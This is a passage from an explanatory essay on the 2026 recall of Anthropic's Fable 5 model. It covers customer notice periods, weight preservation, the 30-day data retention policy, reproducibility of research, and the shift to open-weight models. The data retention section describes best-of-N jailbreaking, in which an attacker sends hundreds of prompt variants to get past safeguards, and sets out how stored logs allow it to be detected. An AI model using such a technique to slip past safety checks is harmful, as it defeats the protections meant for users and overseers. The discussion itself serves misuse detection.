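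Notice periods make planned retirements less disruptive for customers. Anthropic, for example, promises customers who use its endpoint at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A developer that has found a serious danger can't wait two months to recall a model, so its customers don't get the same protection. Forrester adds that the law may forbid the developer to warn them.

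In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models to users and researchers and the possibility that the models have interests that matter morally. Anthropic can therefore bring a retired model back, but it isn't obliged to, and users can't run the model in the meantime.

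Preserving weights also makes security harder. A developer that promises never to delete its weights gives up the only permanent way to shut the model down. It has to guard the weights against theft for as long as they remain dangerous, even after the model has stopped earning money.

### Privacy and the 30-day record

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Forrester argues that the company could have kept serving Americans if it had already recorded its users' citizenship. But it would then have held sensitive data on a vast number of people who had done nothing wrong.

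Finding misuse requires a different kind of record. Before Fable 5, some businesses had zero data retention, which meant Anthropic did not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required 30 days of storage, including for customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

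Anthropic's reason was that some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it can't detect this pattern.

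By default, Anthropic did not let its staff read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, the automatic checks had flagged it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required keeping it.

Many businesses still objected to the data retention policy. The day after Fable 5's release, news broke that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. Banks, hospitals and law firms had trouble using a model that stored their confidential files. Anthropic conceded in June that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

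Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September, after discussing the problem with more than 100 business customers and designing a new system in response (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). The data needed for monitoring will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer can decide who reviews flagged activity. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until then, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. OpenAI had announced a system with a similar purpose in August.

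Customer-controlled storage should work well when the customer is a victim. Anthropic says some of the misuse it found involved stolen credentials, and a company whose account has been hijacked has good reason to help. A customer who is the attacker does not, so much depends on what Anthropic's automatic checks can still detect. Anthropic can close accounts whoever controls the storage, but it may have less evidence for deciding which ones to close when the customer does.

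A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers gets far more privacy because nobody else has to see its prompts, but this also prevents outsiders from noticing if someone misuses the model.

### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Researchers can check one another's results by repeating experiments on a hosted model only while the developer keeps offering it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After researchers complained, OpenAI offered to keep the model available to them through a special program. Some of the papers probably did not depend on Codex for their main result, so a hundred is an upper limit on the number the shutdown could have harmed.

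A model can also change while its name stays the same. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 in March 2023, and again in June, whether particular numbers were prime. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the fact that the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step, so GPT-4 had not necessarily become worse at mathematics. But anyone who had published the March figure could no longer reproduce it in June with the same prompts.

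OpenAI and other developers have since offered dated versions of many models, which reduces the problem until they retire those versions, but some models still come without one. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) describes three experiments on whether Claude Opus 5 more readily accepts a false claim when it appears to come from a software tool. The researchers ran them on 9, 13 and 14 August. Anthropic's endpoint gave no identifier beyond the name "claude-opus-5", so they treated the date of each run as part of the result. If someone repeats the experiments next year and gets a different result, it will be hard to tell whether the first finding was a fluke or Anthropic had changed the model.

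Other research is impossible without the weights, even while the model is available. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the calculations inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Tse and colleagues note that some of this work, and some safety research, needs direct access to the weights, which an endpoint doesn't provide. They also acknowledge that an open-weight release lets researchers repeat tests of the finished model but not its training, which requires the data and the code.

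Developers could let outside researchers study a model's internals on the developers' own machines. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list third-party access to models as an unsolved problem and warn that broad access may conflict with security. Meta's first LLaMA model, for example, leaked after Meta gave the weights to researchers. Keeping the model on the developer's machines avoids handing out copies, but it lets the developer decide who may study the model and turn away critics. If the developer preserved the weights and agreed to run the model again, researchers could at least repeat old experiments.

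### Control in a few hands

Keeping models recallable lets a few companies, and the governments that can pressure them, decide who may use the models. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights spread this power. Smaller firms can build products without a leading developer's permission, and communities can adapt a model to a language that its developer has neglected. Outsiders can also check the developer's safety claims themselves. Z.AI, which helped write their framework, releases open-weight models and so has a stake in this argument, but the framework also discusses the risks at length.

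Some concentration remains even with open weights. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, so a flaw in one of them can spread to many products. But the developer of a popular open-weight model can't take it away from people who already have it. For a company worried about losing access, that matters more than the number of developers.

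Toh and Jain propose a compromise in which only the most dangerous models stay hosted. They sort AI systems into three tiers:

- Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could download them without giving a name.
- Models for research and development would require registration and closer monitoring as their abilities grew, and some could still be open-weight.
- The most capable models would be available only to identified users through an endpoint or a similar controlled arrangement, and the provider could cut them off.

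Toh and Jain would sort systems into tiers by their capability, their autonomy, the harm they could do in their field, and their purpose and safety record. The highest result on any of these would decide the tier, so a developer could not put a dangerous model in the first tier by calling it educational. They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the boundaries between tiers.

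The proposal would preserve most of the benefits of openness if those bodies could tell at what point models become dangerous. They would also need every capable developer to comply. If developers in one country kept their best models hosted while those in another published theirs, users might lose the benefits of openness for the first country's models without anyone gaining the power to recall the second country's.

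In 2024, a US government agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to Toh and Jain. It recommended building the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they became more capable. Models have improved a great deal since, so the agency's conclusion is a weak guide to the models of 2026.

### Whether the shutdown moved users to open-weight models

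If customers respond to a recall by switching to open-weight models, they will rely more on models that nobody can recall. Vercel reports that open-weight models processed 11% of the tokens passing through its service in April 2026 and 29% in June, which could reflect such a switch.

But the rise began before the suspension. The marketplace OpenRouter has a much higher open-weight share than Vercel. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz put OpenRouter's open-weight share at 69.1% of the traffic he could classify by 2 June, ten days before the government's order. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which uses OpenRouter's figures for the ten largest developers, shows closed models leading 60–40 in March and open models leading 60–40 by mid-June. The two shares are calculated differently, so the lower figure for mid-June doesn't mean that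 open-weight use had fallen.

Price explains the rise better. On Vercel's service, open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens in June for less than 4% of the spending. Most of their growth came from DeepSeek. Z.AI's new GLM 5.2, at about a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8, also became available through an endpoint on 16 June, four days after the order. Some customers would presumably have tried it even if Fable 5 had still been on sale. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, likewise describes tokens getting cheaper as Chinese open models grew.

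Fable 5 was also too small a part of the market to account for the change. Anthropic's models processed 32% of Vercel's tokens in June. Even if Opus 4.8 had handled all of them, 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Opus 4.8 would come to only about 7% of Vercel's tokens, assuming requests of similar length. So even if every Fable 5 user had switched to an open-weight model for the whole month, that would explain at most about 7 of the 18 percentage points.

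The study of Claude Code users found that many moved to Opus 4.8, but it could not follow people who left Claude altogether. Vercel's spending figures suggest that some of the other business went to OpenAI, another closed developer. Between May and June, Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% to 61% and OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Monthly totals can't show which customers moved or why.

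A better test would track Fable 5 users' daily use of open-weight models. If the shutdown drove them to switch, that use should jump after 12 June and fall back, at least partly, after 1 July. None of these sources reports this. The available data therefore show a strong move to open-weight models during 2026 but no clear effect of the recall.

These figures also measure use rather than the number of copies. Vercel's 29% counts requests to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.AI on the developers' own servers. A customer who switches to one of these services doesn't receive the weights, and the developer can still cut off their access. But the customer can also download the same model and run it without the developer, which was never possible with Fable 5.

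The suspension lasted only 19 days, and customers had a good hosted substitute throughout. A longer suspension, or one that covered several developers, might have a larger effect. Forrester told its clients not to abandon American models in response to the order, but advised them to keep exploring models they could run locally "to avoid external control". A company that downloads an open-weight model will have a copy that no order to Anthropic can affect.
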